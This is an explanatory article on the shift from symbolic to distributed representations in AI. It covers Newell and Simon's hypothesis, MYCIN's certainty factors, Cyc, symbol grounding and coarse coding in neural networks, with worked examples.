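# The shift from symbolic to distributed representations in artificial intelligence

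## Symbolic and distributed representations, and when each prevailed

Artificial intelligence (AI) programs have represented the things they deal with in two main ways. In symbolic AI, a program uses symbol structures, which are expressions that combine discrete symbols in a definite arrangement, such as loves(John, Mary). The program processes these expressions by their form alone. The other approach uses a neural network, a large collection of simple units with adjustable links between them, which stores what it has learned as patterns of numbers. Connectionism is the attempt to explain or build intelligence with such networks. Symbolic AI led the field for most of the second half of the twentieth century. Neural networks overtook it in the 2010s, and the strongest AI systems of 2026 all have one at their core. Researchers still disagree about what that change showed.

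### What a representation is

Davis, Shrobe and Szolovits (1993), in *What is a knowledge representation?*, describe a representation as a surrogate, something inside a reasoner that stands in for things outside it. A program that plans the assembly of a bicycle works on substitutes for the parts, so its mistakes don't damage them. A substitute counts as a representation because it corresponds to something in the world. A bare graph, made of dots and arrows in computer memory, may contain a loop, but a graph that records who is whose parent may not, because nobody can be their own ancestor. This restriction comes from the facts about families that the graph represents.

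A representation must also be used. In *Computer Science as Empirical Inquiry*, Newell and Simon (1976) wrote that an expression designates an object if, given the expression, a system can affect the object or behave in ways that depend on it. By this definition, a list of accurate facts about birds represents nothing to a program that never consults it. Newell and Simon wrote the definition for symbols, but a list of numbers can also meet it.

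### One set of facts, stored three ways

*A mathematical theory of semantic development in deep neural networks* (Saxe, McClelland and Ganguli, 2018) uses a toy world of four living things: a canary, a salmon, an oak and a rose. Only the animals can move. Each living thing also has one property of its own: the canary can fly, the salmon can swim, the oak has bark and the rose has petals.

A programmer working symbolically might store the animal half of this as seven statements:

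```
isa(canary, bird)    isa(bird, animal)    can(bird, fly)
isa(salmon, fish)    isa(fish, animal)    can(fish, swim)
can(animal, move)
```

The program applies one rule to these facts: if isa(x, y) and can(y, p), then can(x, p). No line states that canaries move, but the program can infer it by applying the rule twice, first to conclude that birds move because animals do, and then that canaries move because birds do. Since x, y and p are variables, which any symbol can fill, adding the line isa(robin, bird) is enough for the program to conclude that robins fly and move. Adding isa(penguin, bird) makes it conclude that penguins fly, so somebody has to write an exception.

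A neural network can store the same facts. It is made of units, each holding a single number called its activity. A weight is the adjustable strength of a link between two units, and the network learns by changing its weights. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Connectionism* gives the standard account of how a unit's activity is computed. The activity of each unit that feeds it is multiplied by the weight of the link, and the products are added up. In symbols, $a_j = f(\sum_i w_{ij}\, a_i)$, where $f$ is a simple adjustment of the sum, such as a cut-off. When a weight is negative, an active sender reduces the receiver's activity.

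The most direct way to use such a network is to give the canary, the salmon and each property a unit of their own. Links of weight 1 run from the canary unit to the "move" and "fly" units, so turning on the canary unit turns on those two. This is a localist representation, in which one unit stands for one item. Hinton, McClelland and Rumelhart (1986) acknowledge in *Distributed Representations* that it is easy to understand, because the layout of the network copies the layout of the knowledge. But a robin needs a new unit with its own links, and in this simple version it inherits nothing from the canary.

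In a distributed representation, each item is a pattern over many units, and each unit helps represent many items. Suppose three shared units represent all the living things, with the activities in the table. Each row of three numbers is a vector, a list of numbers that also defines a point in space. A property unit takes a weighted sum of the three activities and turns on if the result is above one half. The weights into "move" are (1, 0, 0) and the weights into "fly" are (1, 1, 0), so the "fly" sum is 1 + 1 = 2 for the canary and 1 − 1 = 0 for the salmon.

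| Item | Activities of the three units | Sum at "move" | Sum at "fly" | Sum at "eats seeds" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Canary | 1, 1, 0 | 1 | 2 | 1 |
| Robin | 1, 0.8, 0 | 1 | 1.8 | 0.9 |
| Salmon | 1, −1, 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Oak | −1, 0, 1 | −1 | −1 | −0.5 |
| Rose | −1, 0, −1 | −1 | −1 | −0.5 |

The network was given no facts about the robin, but the robin's pattern is close to the canary's, so the existing weights give it similar properties. The last column shows what happens when the network learns a new fact about canaries alone, that they eat seeds. Learning raises the weights from the units that are active for the canary, here to (0.5, 0.5, 0), so the network also treats the robin as a seed-eater, but not the salmon.

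Hinton and colleagues make the same point with apes. If a network learns that chimpanzees like onions, its estimate of how likely gorillas are to like them also rises, because the two patterns are similar. If it then learns that gibbons and orangutans dislike onions, the estimate for gorillas falls again, provided that all the ape patterns share one part and differ in the rest. The corrections move the onion knowledge from the shared part to the part specific to chimpanzees. This spillover between similar patterns helps only when similar things behave alike. When the task is to remember unrelated facts exactly, it is a problem known as interference.

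The units in the table are easy to read because the first separates animals from plants, but a network's units need not be so clear. Saxe and colleagues found that, in the simplified networks they analysed, learning fixes the inner patterns only up to an arbitrary rotation. For example, one can rotate the table's first two columns so that the canary becomes (0.2, 1.4, 0), the salmon (1.4, −0.2, 0) and the plants (−0.8, −0.6, ±1). If one also changes the "move" weights to (0.8, 0.6, 0) and the others to match, every sum in the table stays the same. But no single unit tracks "animal" any more, and it takes two units to tell whether a thing can move. The same problem accounts for much of the difficulty of reading trained networks.

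Besides generalising automatically, a distributed code can be more precise than a localist one, and Hinton and colleagues give a geometric argument for this. Each unit is active when a point lies inside its own circular zone. As the point moves along a line, the code changes whenever it crosses the edge of a zone, so precision depends on how many zones the line meets. For $n$ zones of radius $r$ in a space of $k$ dimensions, that number is proportional to $n r^{k-1}$, so large, overlapping zones locate the point more precisely than small ones. For an edge in three-dimensional space, which takes six numbers to specify, doubling the radius improves precision by a factor of $2^5 = 32$. In the localist scheme, which has one small zone for each distinguishable location, precision grows only as the $k$th root of the number of units. The advantage of large zones disappears if many points crowd together,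 because every unit is then active and the pattern no longer discriminates between positions.

Distributed representations also have trouble representing several items at once. Suppose one group of units records a dot's horizontal position and another its vertical position. If the network is shown two dots, two horizontal units and two vertical units come on, and nothing in the pattern indicates which goes with which. Marking which item fills which position is called binding, and sentences need it too. If the patterns for John, Mary and loving are all active, the network has no record of who loves whom. In a symbol structure, the arrangement of the symbols provides this information. For distributed representations, Hinton and colleagues suggest using a separate group of units for each role, one for the lover and one for the loved.

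LibreTexts' *Local versus Distributed Representations* recounts the philosopher Tim van Gelder's 1991 observation that connectionists use "distributed" in several senses, some of which fail to separate networks from classical symbolic machines. One common sense is merely that an item takes up many units. An ordinary computer meets that standard, since it stores the word "cat" as a string of 24 ones and zeros in switches that hold other words at other times. The three-unit network differs from the computer in that similar patterns have similar effects. The computer's codes for "cat" and "car" are also nearly alike, but a program that is given a fact about cats does not extend it to cars.

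### Three contrasts that people run together

*Is Mathematics Obsolete?* (Avigad, 2025) quotes a well-known summary by Yoshua Bengio, Yann LeCun and Geoffrey Hinton, three pioneers of modern neural networks. They describe one paradigm as "hand-designed rules of inference" operating on hand-designed symbolic expressions, and the other as learning representations from data. The summary describes the two extremes fairly, but it combines the format of the knowledge (symbol structures or distributed patterns) with its origin (people wrote it or the system learned it). Many writers also combine both with a third contrast, between logical and statistical reasoning. These three contrasts can easily vary independently.

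Symbolic representations can be learned as well as programmed by hand. McClelland, Rumelhart and Hinton did not favor symbolic learning, but in *The Appeal of Parallel Distributed Processing* they describe a tradition of it that includes work by Patrick Winston in 1975 and John Anderson in 1983. Programs in that tradition compare particular cases and formulate explicit general rules from them, which are as symbolic as rules written by a programmer.

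The same chapter also describes a localist neural network whose links come straight from a table of facts rather than from training. It represents 27 members of two fictional gangs, the Jets and the Sharks. Each man has his own unit, with two-way links to units for his name, gang, age, education, marital status and occupation. Activating "Shark" and "in his 20s" sends activity to the one man who fits, Ken, and then to the rest of his properties. Activating "Jet" alone makes the network settle on a typical Jet (single, in his 20s, with a junior high school education), although no actual Jet has all the typical values. Localist networks can therefore generalise too when activity flows in both directions, and Hinton and colleagues concede that the line between such networks and distributed ones is hard to draw cleanly.

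Even a fully distributed network can be built by hand. McClelland and colleagues use four units for the sight of an object and four for its smell, and choose the sixteen weights between them so that the pattern for seeing a rose produces the pattern for smelling one. They then start with a blank network and apply a simple learning rule, which strengthens each link in proportion to the product of the activities at its two ends. Repeated pairings of sight and smell produce the same sixteen weights. Adding these to the sixteen weights for a grilled steak gives one set that handles both associations, because the two sight patterns are uncorrelated. Localist representations can also be combined with learning. *Localist LLMs with Recruitment Learning* (2025) proposes language models that dedicate particular units to particular concepts and recruit more units as new concepts need them.

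A history that divides AI into only symbolic and distributed approaches leaves out statistical methods, which had replaced hand-written rules in much work on speech and language well before neural networks did. Davis and colleagues traced AI's ideas of intelligent reasoning to five fields, placing neural networks under biology and probabilistic systems under statistics. Speech recognisers of the 1990s ran mostly on hidden Markov models, which step through a set of discrete states with probabilities estimated from recordings. Support vector machines, a popular way of sorting examples into classes, looked for the boundary that best divided them. Neither method was a system of written rules or a neural network. A probabilistic grammar is both symbolic and statistical, because its rules build ordinary sentence trees and counts from a body of text determine how likely each rule is.

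Goel (2021), in *Looking back, looking ahead*, thinks the usual labels mislead for a related reason. In his view, the symbolic school is committed to using prior knowledge, and the connectionist school to learning associations from large amounts of data with little prior knowledge, which makes their dispute a recent version of the one between rationalism and empiricism. He adds that the two camps can disagree about whether a given network is symbolic or connectionist, because symbolicists count the designer's choices, such as a structure that recognises an object wherever it appears in the picture, as prior knowledge. This account captures much of the practical dispute but leaves out how knowledge is represented. A system that learned everything from data and stored it as symbol structures would be connectionist by Goel's test, though most connectionists would probably not classify it that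 way.

### Dates

In 1943 Warren McCulloch and Walter Pitts showed how networks of idealised neurons could carry out logical operations. The Dartmouth workshop launched AI as a field in 1956, and Avigad notes that its participants were already discussing neural networks and machine learning. Frank Rosenblatt introduced the perceptron, an early network that could learn, in 1958. In 1969 Marvin Minsky and Seymour Papert published *Perceptrons*, on the limits of such networks. Symbolic AI was by then the dominant approach. Its main commercial product, the expert system, applied specialists' knowledge as if-then rules and spread from around 1980. The two *Parallel Distributed Processing* volumes revived neural networks in 1986. Rogers and McClelland describe this revival as a response to the shortcomings of the symbolic approach, which was still dominant.

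Even after the revival, statistical methods led much of the field in the 1990s and 2000s. In 2012 a neural network won the ImageNet image-recognition contest by a wide margin. In 2017 researchers at Google introduced the transformer, the network design behind today's large language models. As of 2026, distributed representations dominate nearly every branch of AI, and symbolic programs work mostly alongside networks, as calculators, compilers and checkers. An early example in Avigad's essay is AlphaProof, a learning system that solved three of the six problems at the 2024 International Mathematical Olympiad by working in Lean, a symbolic language for writing proofs that a computer can check.

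### Five views and what divides them

On the symbolic view, intelligence requires symbol structures and operations on them. On the distributed view, symbol structures were a bad guess about how minds work, and learned patterns replace them. On the implementation view, a mind may well be a neural network, but the network is only the hardware that runs a symbol system. On the approximation view, symbols and rules roughly describe what vectors do. McClelland and colleagues compare this to the way atoms in chemistry summarise the behaviour of the particles inside them. On the combination view, it is sensible to build systems that contain both symbol structures and learned patterns.

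Researchers do not always hold only one of these views. In 1986, Hinton and colleagues described distributed representations as a way of implementing rules and semantic networks (webs of linked concepts), and warned readers against treating them as an alternative to these schemes. This sounds like the implementation view. But they added that the higher-level schemes may capture only the coarse features of what the machinery does, which is the approximation view.

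Much of the argument concerns structure. A mind that can think that John loves Mary can also think that Mary loves John, a property called systematicity. Symbol structures explain it easily, since the same parts fit either slot, and Jerry Fodor and Zenon Pylyshyn built their 1988 defence of the symbolic view on it. Chater and Oaksford (1990), in *Autonomy, implementation and cognitive architecture*, replied that the defence assumed connectionists do without structured representations, when several had already tried to build them into networks. It remains unclear whether a network can learn to recombine familiar parts from examples alone and, if one can, whether it has symbols inside or works some other way. It is also unclear whether a rule such as "add -ed for the past tense" describes part of the mechanism or only summarises the output. Another open question is how far the field changed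 sides because of arguments and evidence, and how far because of computing power, data, funding and scores on shared tests.

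## Intelligence as operations on symbols

The best-known statement of the symbolic view is the physical symbol system hypothesis, which Allen Newell and Herbert Simon proposed in their 1975 Turing Award lecture: "A physical symbol system has the necessary and sufficient means for general intelligent action." They meant it as an empirical claim, like the claim that all living things consist of cells, and they accepted that it could turn out to be false.

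### The physical symbol system hypothesis

A symbol, in their sense, is a physical pattern that can be part of a larger arrangement called an expression. A physical symbol system contains expressions and processes that create, modify, copy and destroy them. Some expressions designate objects, in the sense explained earlier. Others stand for processes, which the system can carry out, as a computer does with a line of a program. The system must also let any symbol stand for anything, be able to build any expression and alter it in any way, keep each expression until something changes it, and have room for a practically unlimited number of expressions. General-purpose computers come very close to this description.

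"Necessary" means that anything with general intelligence, people included, will prove on analysis to be a physical symbol system. "Sufficient" means that any physical symbol system, if it is large enough, can be organised further to become generally intelligent. General intelligence is judged by the human standard, which is behaviour that suits the system's ends and adapts to its surroundings, within some limits of speed and complexity.

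The sufficiency claim is hard to refute, because a program's failure may only show that nobody has organised it properly yet. A generally intelligent neural network running on a digital computer would also confirm the claim, since the computer is a physical symbol system, but it would not show that symbolic rules produce intelligence. Newell and Simon anticipated this problem. They wrote that the hypothesis makes a claim about the architecture of the intelligent system itself, which goes beyond the familiar point that a universal computer can run any computation that someone can specify. The symbolic view therefore differs from its rivals on necessity. A brain or network that reasoned well but contained nothing that behaved like symbols in expressions would refute the necessity claim.

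Newell and Simon's evidence that symbol systems are sufficient for intelligence was the progress of AI programs over twenty years, such as chess programs that had gone from barely playing legally to competing with serious amateurs. Their evidence that symbol systems are necessary came from psychology, where researchers recorded people thinking aloud as they solved problems and then wrote symbolic programs to reproduce the steps. They also argued that the rival theories they considered, behaviourism and Gestalt psychology, had never shown how their mechanisms could produce intelligent behaviour in complex tasks. This argument was reasonable in 1975 but much weaker a decade later, when connectionists had working models as precise as any symbolic program.

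### Common sense stated in logic

John McCarthy, who coined the term "artificial intelligence" in 1955, had already proposed a different way to reach the same end. Newell and Simon wanted to know how people solve problems. McCarthy wanted to state what people know, in logic, so that a machine could deduce what to do. His *Programs with Common Sense* (1959) described an "advice taker", a program that people would improve by telling it things instead of rewriting it. His example was a man at his desk who wants to get to the airport. Some of the premises are:

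```
at(I, desk)         at(desk, home)      at(car, home)
at(home, county)    at(airport, county)
walkable(home)      drivable(county)    want(at(I, airport))
```

The program is also given general statements. One is that *at* is transitive, so a desk at a home in the county is also in the county. Another is that a person can walk between any two spots in a walkable place. The program should then deduce that the first step of the trip is to walk from the desk to the car, written do(go(desk, car, walking)).

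The logician Yehoshua Bar-Hillel heard McCarthy's paper at a conference in England in 1958 and replied that it belonged in the "Journal of Half-Baked Ideas". In *Discussion of the Paper*, he pointed out that the example's conclusion does not really follow from its premises, since a taxi might be cheaper and the example leaves out time. His more serious question was how a machine with millions of facts in memory would pick out the few that matter to its problem. McCarthy answered that the example was only a device for thinking about kinds of reasoning, and that the conceptual difficulties already arose at this small scale, so complexity would be easy to add once they were solved. He explained that he used general statements because a separate sentence for every pair of places in the county would require about half a million sentences for a thousand places. That is a good answer about how to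 store knowledge compactly, but it doesn't address how to find the relevant part.

### A search for a proof

Newell and Simon conceived the Logic Theorist in December 1955, and National Academies Press' *Allen Newell* calls it the first heuristic problem-solving program, meaning one that uses rules of thumb to decide what to try. It proved theorems from *Principia Mathematica*, in which Alfred North Whitehead and Bertrand Russell tried to derive mathematics from logic. A cut-down version with three axioms is enough to show the method. A and B can be any formulas:

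```
Axiom 1:   (A or A) implies A
Axiom 2:   A implies (B or A)
Axiom 3:   (A or B) implies (B or A)
```

The program must prove "p implies p", which is obvious to a person, using only the axioms and three moves. Substitution replaces the letters of an axiom with formulas, and the program is finished if the result is the goal. Chaining works on a goal of the form "X implies Z". The program finds an axiom that yields "Y implies Z" and takes "X implies Y" as its new goal. Detachment works on any goal Z. The program finds an axiom that yields "Y implies Z" and takes Y as its new goal.

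The program tries substitution and fails, because every axiom has an "or" on at least one side and the goal has none. It then looks for new goals, and only Axiom 1 provides any:

- Chaining gives "p implies (p or p)", because Axiom 1 already guarantees that "(p or p) implies p".
- Detachment, with the whole goal in place of A, gives "(p implies p) or (p implies p)".

The program now follows a rule of thumb and works on the shortest goal, "p implies (p or p)". This is Axiom 2 with p in place of both letters, so the proof is complete. Working on the longer goal would have wasted time, because detachment from it leads back to "p implies p" by Axiom 2, back to itself by Axiom 3, or to a goal twice as long by Axiom 1.

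Newell and Simon saw all problem solving as a symbol system generating structures and modifying them step by step until one passes a test. In their view, the system's intelligence lies in choosing well what to try next. The Logic Theorist chose well enough to prove 38 of the first 52 theorems in *Principia*, according to *Newell, Simon & Shaw Develop the First Artificial Intelligence Program*, and its proof of theorem 2.85 was better than the book's. But *Conjoined Twins*, in Communications of the ACM, recounts that the same techniques disappointed in the General Problem Solver, which Newell and Simon wrote to extend them to other kinds of problem.

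### A chain of rules with certainty figures

In the 1960s and 1970s a group at Stanford University turned from general methods to specialised knowledge. Their DENDRAL program worked out the structure of chemical compounds, and their later MYCIN program advised doctors on bacterial infections. Both were expert systems, which *The Context of the MYCIN Experiments* describes as having two main parts: a knowledge base, mostly if-then rules in MYCIN, and an inference engine that applies them.

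The streptococcus and group D rules below come from Shortliffe's *Details of the Consultation System*. The penicillin rule is invented to make the chain longer. The number after each name is a certainty factor, which the expert who supplied the rule chose on a scale from −1 (certainly false) to 1 (certainly true).

```
Streptococcus rule (0.7)
   IF the organism is gram-positive, round, and grows in chains
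   THEN it is a streptococcus

Group D rule (0.8)
   IF the culture came from the throat, and the organism is a streptococcus
   THEN it does not belong to group D

Penicillin rule (0.9)
   IF the organism is a streptococcus, and does not belong to group D
   THEN penicillin is suitable
```

MYCIN reasons backwards from its goal. To find out whether penicillin is suitable, it looks for rules that could answer the question and finds the penicillin rule, which depends on whether the organism is a streptococcus. A laboratory may already have identified the organism, so the program asks the doctor, who answers "unknown". It then tries the streptococcus rule and asks about stain, shape and growth. The doctor is sure of the stain and the shape but only 8 out of 10 certain that the organism grows in chains. To check the remaining condition, the program tries the group D rule and asks where the culture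 came from. The doctor answers that it came from the throat.

MYCIN takes the certainty of a rule's least certain condition and multiplies it by the rule's own figure:

| Conclusion | Least certain condition | Rule's figure | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Streptococcus | 0.8 (grows in chains) | 0.7 | 0.56 |
| Not group D | 0.56 (streptococcus) | 0.8 | 0.45 |
| Penicillin suitable | 0.45 (not group D) | 0.9 | 0.40 |

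When a second rule supports the same conclusion, MYCIN combines their certainties, $X$ and $Y$, as $X + Y(1 - X)$. If other evidence for streptococcus came to 0.5, the total would rise from 0.56 to 0.78. MYCIN treats a condition as false if its certainty is 0.2 or less, a threshold its designers chose by trial. Certainty falls with each link in the chain, and four more links at 0.8 would take the penicillin conclusion below that threshold.

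The method worked within its field. In *An Evaluation of MYCIN's Advice*, published by Victor Yu and colleagues in 1979, MYCIN and nine human prescribers each prescribed treatment for the same ten cases of meningitis. Eight specialists then judged all 100 prescriptions without knowing which were the program's. They found 65% of MYCIN's prescriptions acceptable, against 42.5% to 62.5% for five members of the Stanford medical faculty. The study covered only ten cases, and MYCIN never went into routine use, but it had at least matched specialists at a task that takes people years to learn.

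### What symbols explain well

People can follow an argument through as many steps as it takes. A symbol system can too, because each step outputs an expression that can be the input to the next. Only time and memory limit the number of steps. (MYCIN's conclusions become less certain over long chains only because its rules are uncertain.) Generalisation is exact for a similar reason. In the proof above, p could stand for any formula, however long or unlike those the program had met, and the steps would still be valid. Developers now pair neural networks with proof checkers to get this exactness. The symbolic view explains systematicity by the same freedom to put any symbol in any position.

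Because people can read the rules, they can also follow a program's reasoning. A doctor who wondered why MYCIN was asking a question could type WHY and see the chain of rules behind it. Developers could also add knowledge one rule at a time. The software indexed each new rule by the subject of its conclusions, so MYCIN could use it at once without anyone specifying its links to other rules. The order of the rules did not affect the advice. The team had first tried to model infectious disease as a semantic network, but the doctors found chained rules easier to understand and criticise. The rule base grew from about 200 rules in 1975 to almost 500 by 1978.

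The readability of the rules had limits, though. *The Epistemology of a Rule-Based Expert System* describes the knowledge that MYCIN's rules leave out. One rule tells the program not to give tetracycline to children under eight. The rule omits the reason, that the drug stains growing teeth, so the program could repeat the rule but not justify it or tell when an exception was worth making. The order of conditions inside a rule could also rely on unstated common sense. One rule checks that the patient is over 17 before it asks about alcoholism, but doesn't explain why.

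### The cost of knowledge, and brittleness

The builders of an expert system had to get its rules from human experts. This was slow, because experts often could not state how they reached a judgment until they saw a program get it wrong. Edward Feigenbaum, who led the Stanford work with the geneticist Joshua Lederberg, called this step the bottleneck of the whole enterprise. Maintaining the rules also cost money. The computer maker DEC used an expert system called XCON to configure its orders, and it had to keep a permanent staff to rewrite thousands of rules as its products changed.

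Symbolic researchers had two practical replies, which were to build better tools and to have programs learn the rules. The MYCIN group removed the medical knowledge from its program and reused the inference engine for other subjects. It also wrote software that let experts enter and correct rules themselves. Ryszard Michalski and Richard Chilausky had a program learn rules for diagnosing soybean diseases in 1980. The rules it induced from examples ranked the correct disease first in 97.6% of test cases, compared with 71.8% for rules drawn from an expert. So the main difficulty was getting rules from experts through interviews, rather than representing knowledge in symbols. But people still had to choose the features the program used to describe each plant.

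Brittleness was a harder problem. Expert systems performed well on cases their rules covered but could fail absurdly on cases just outside them. For a patient with cholera, MYCIN would recommend two weeks of tetracycline, which would kill the bacteria, but the patient would probably have died of dehydration long before. No rule covered dehydration, and the program had no general knowledge of what a patient is or what treatment is for. Its builders had chosen their subject partly to avoid such problems. An MIT course lists among the reasons for the choice that the domain was "small" and "isolated". *From Protoscience to Epistemic Monoculture* (Koch and Peterson, 2024) describes how funders had lost patience with the gap between promise and performance by the end of the 1980s.

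### Combinatorial explosion

If each step of a search offers $B$ choices and the solution lies $D$ steps away, the search tree has about $B^D$ branches. Ten choices at each of ten steps give ten billion branches. Newell and Simon treated this growth as the central obstacle and thought that faster computers would not remove it. They proposed using knowledge to reduce the search. They noted that chess grandmasters seldom explore more than a hundred branches, while the programs of the day might explore a million. Grandmasters can search less because they recognise something like 50,000 familiar patterns on the board, each of which suggests what to do.

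They were too pessimistic about brute force in chess, since IBM's Deep Blue beat the world champion in 1997 by examining around 200 million positions a second. Their broader point held for problems with more choices at each step. It also supported the case for distributed representations, because 50,000 patterns that a player recognises at a glance and can hardly describe are much closer to what a neural network learns than to rules an expert could dictate.

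A good representation can also remove the need for search. If two diagonally opposite corners are cut from a chessboard, can 31 dominoes cover the remaining 62 squares? Trying every arrangement would take far too long. But the missing corners have the same colour, and each domino covers one square of each colour, so no covering exists. Newell and Simon admitted that how a program might find such a representation for itself was "largely unexplored territory".

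### Dreyfus on common sense

The philosopher Hubert Dreyfus took Bar-Hillel's question about relevance much further in a 1965 report for the RAND Corporation and in his book *What Computers Can't Do* (1972). He argued that whether a fact matters depends on the situation. The fact that his car is at home matters to a man who has to reach the airport, unless the road has flooded or his wife needs the car. A program that works by rules needs more rules to tell it which facts matter when. Those rules also hold only in some situations, so they need rules of their own, without end. Dreyfus thought people escape this regress because their understanding rests on bodily skills, habits and concerns rather than on a set of facts. For example, most people know how close to stand to a stranger in conversation, but hardly anyone could write down the rule.

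A defender of symbols can say that the regress of rules stops at procedures the machine runs without consulting any further rule. This is a good reply to the claim that rules could never be enough in principle, but it does much less to answer the practical worry that nobody can find all the procedures and write them down.

Symbolic researchers took the practical worry seriously. In 1974 Marvin Minsky proposed frames, which are packages of default expectations about a familiar situation, such as a child's birthday party, that a program keeps until it learns otherwise. McCarthy and others developed logics with default rules, such as that birds fly unless something is abnormal about them, so that a penguin no longer caused a contradiction. In 1986 Steve Hanks and Drew McDermott showed a problem with these logics, using a story in which someone loads a gun, waits, and then fires it at a man.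 The program should assume that things stay as they are unless something changes them. But that assumption supported the conclusion that the man dies and the conclusion that he lives, because the gun somehow came unloaded during the wait, equally well. Later logics handled the example, but each repair required new research, even though a child can understand the story.

Dreyfus was right that common sense would not come from written rules, at least not with the effort anyone has so far put into writing them. His larger claim, that common sense requires a body and a human way of life, looks weaker now that language models have learned a great deal of everyday knowledge from text alone.

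### Cyc

Douglas Lenat drew the opposite lesson from brittleness. He thought programs needed far more knowledge, and that people should write it for them. He used to say that a medical program would diagnose measles in a rusty car. In 1984, at a research consortium in Texas, he began Cyc, a project to enter into a computer the things that encyclopedias leave out because every reader already knows them, such as that people who die stay dead or that a person can't be in two places at once. In 1986 he estimated that the job would take about 250,000 rules and 350 person-years. After that, Cyc was supposed to have enough knowledge to learn the rest by reading.

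Cyc's staff wrote the statements in a formal language descended from logic. They soon found that they could not keep all the statements consistent in a single set, because some, such as "vampires exist", are true in novels but false in hospitals, so they divided the knowledge into thousands of internally consistent contexts. An early example shows why Cyc needed so much detail. It contained the information that people have no electrical parts, and when it processed a story about a man shaving with an electric razor, it generated a question about whether he was still a person while he shaved.

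By 2017 Cyc held about 25 million rules and facts, the product of more than a thousand person-years. Even allowing that most of these were plain facts, this was far more than Lenat had estimated, and Cyc had still not reached the point where it would learn mainly by reading. Explosion also returned, as general-purpose deduction over so many statements was too slow, and Lenat's team came to rely on more than a thousand special-purpose reasoning modules. His company, Cycorp, sold the system for specific uses, including in hospitals, and stopped distributing its free public version in 2017. In one of his last papers before his death in 2023, Lenat and the psychologist Gary Marcus argued that Cyc's explicit knowledge could make language models more trustworthy. Cyc is the longest and best-funded test of the idea that written knowledge can be enough, and the returns never began to accelerate as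 Lenat had predicted. This does not prove the idea wrong, since a supporter can always argue that Cyc needed more knowledge.

### How symbols get their meaning

In *The Symbol Grounding Problem* (1990), the psychologist Stevan Harnad argued that when a program only relates symbols to other symbols, any meaning they have comes from the people who read them. He compared this to trying to learn Chinese as a first language from nothing but a Chinese dictionary. Every definition would lead to more Chinese characters, never to a horse or a stone. Giving the program more statements would not answer this objection.

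One reply is that a symbol gets its meaning from its place in a large enough web of other symbols, since the more statements there are about horses, the fewer things besides horses could satisfy them all. Another is that Newell and Simon's definition requires that a system's behaviour can depend on the object a symbol stands for, and MYCIN's advice depends on real bacteria. Harnad would answer that this dependence comes from a doctor looking through a microscope, and that without the doctor "streptococcus" is just a string of letters. The disagreement is partly about what meaning is, but it also matters in practice, because a robot has no doctor to identify objects for it.

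Harnad wanted to keep symbols. He proposed that a system should first learn to sort sensory input into categories, such as *horse* and *striped*, and name each one. It could then combine the names, so that given the description "a horse with stripes", it would recognise a zebra the first time it saw one. He suggested neural networks for the sorting because they could learn from examples which features the members of a category share.

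## Concepts as learned patterns of activity

Harnad wanted a neural network to find the features that members of a category share, and a symbol system to combine the results. Supporters of the distributed view think the network can do both jobs. Much of their case goes back to the 1986 chapter by Hinton and colleagues. The chapter presented distributed representations as a way of implementing symbolic schemes, but the advantages it listed became the main argument for replacing symbols with learned patterns.

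### Coarse coding

A network that records which square of a 30-by-30 board a dot is in needs 900 units if it has one for each square. Coarse coding uses fewer units, each responding to a larger area, called its receptive field. For example, three grids can cover the board, each with cells three squares wide and three squares high and one unit per cell. The second grid is shifted one square up and one square left from the first, and the third is shifted two squares in each direction. Each grid has about 100 cells, so the network needs about 300 units, plus a few dozen where the shifted grids overhang the edges.

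A dot now turns on one unit in each grid. Counting from 0, a dot in column 13 and row 7 turns on cell (4, 2) of the first grid, (4, 2) of the second and (5, 3) of the third. The column numbers add up to 13 and the row numbers to 7, and the sums give the dot's position in the same way for every square on the board. Each unit alone narrows the position only to nine squares, but the three together give it exactly.

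The saving fits Hinton and colleagues' formula from the first section, in which accuracy is proportional to $n r^{k-1}$ for $n$ units with fields of radius $r$ in $k$ dimensions. On a flat board $k$ is 2, so fields three times as wide give the same accuracy with a third of the units, as in the example. Along a line $k$ is 1, and widening the fields does not change the accuracy. The edges mentioned earlier have $k = 6$, so tripling the radius would cut the number of units needed for the same accuracy by a factor of $3^5 = 243$.

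Coarse coding needs the right kind of task as well as well-spread dots. If the dot moves one square to the right, to column 14, two of its three units stay the same, so the network will tend to respond to both squares in the same way. Hinton and colleagues concluded that coarse coding is useful only if the right response to a position is roughly the average of the right responses to its neighbours. That is nearly always true of space at a fine enough scale, but it is much less obvious for words, since "cat" and "cot" look alike and mean quite different things.

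### Generalisation without a stored rule

The same overlap explains the robin in the first section, which the network treated as a seed-eater after learning that canaries eat seeds. Suppose learning adds to each weight an amount proportional to the activity of the unit that sends along it. If the network learns about pattern $p$ with a step of size $\varepsilon$, its response to any other pattern $q$ changes by

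$$\varepsilon\,(p \cdot q) = \varepsilon \sum_i p_i q_i ,$$

which is large when the two patterns have the same units active and zero when they have nothing in common. The canary was (1, 1, 0), so its overlap with itself is 2. With a step of one half, the canary's response rises by 1, the robin's by 0.9 and the salmon's by 0, which are the figures in the table's last column. The network contains no statement that birds eat seeds. How far the new fact spreads depends only on how the patterns lie relative to one another, so everything turns on having good patterns.

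Retrieval from memory works in a similar way. Hinton and colleagues give the example of someone who hears the description "an actor, intelligent, a politician" and comes up with a name, even if part of the description is wrong. A conventional computer stores each record at an address and has trouble finding it from a faulty description. In a distributed memory, the description turns on some of the units, and the links between units fill in the rest of the pattern. When a pattern is not active, the network keeps only the weights that make it possible to rebuild it, and each weight helps to rebuild many patterns. So there is no sharp line between remembering and plausible reconstruction, and the network may settle on a memory of something that never happened. Hinton and colleagues call this confabulation, and Hinton has since used the same word for the false statements that language models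 produce with apparent confidence.

New concepts are also easier to add to a distributed network, which can adjust many weights slightly until a new pattern becomes stable. A localist network has to find a spare unit that already has the right connections. If a million units are each linked at random to ten thousand others, the chance that even one of them is linked to a particular set of six is about one in a million.

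### What happens when units fail

Hinton and colleagues tested the effects of damage on a network that linked 20 three-letter strings to 20 meanings. It had 30 letter units, 30 meaning units and, between them, only 20 units that every word shared. The meanings were random sets of features, so similar spelling did not imply similar meaning. After long training the network produced the right meaning 99.9% of the time, although one unit per word looks like the natural choice for this kind of task.

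Removing one of the shared units slightly raised errors for several words, but no word disappeared. In 10,000 tests on networks with a missing unit, there were 140 errors, in 83 of which the network produced exactly the meaning of a different word. The chapter compares these substitutions to deep dyslexia, a condition that follows some brain injuries, in which a patient shown PEACH may say "apricot". In a network with one unit for each word, removing a unit would destroy one word and leave the others untouched.

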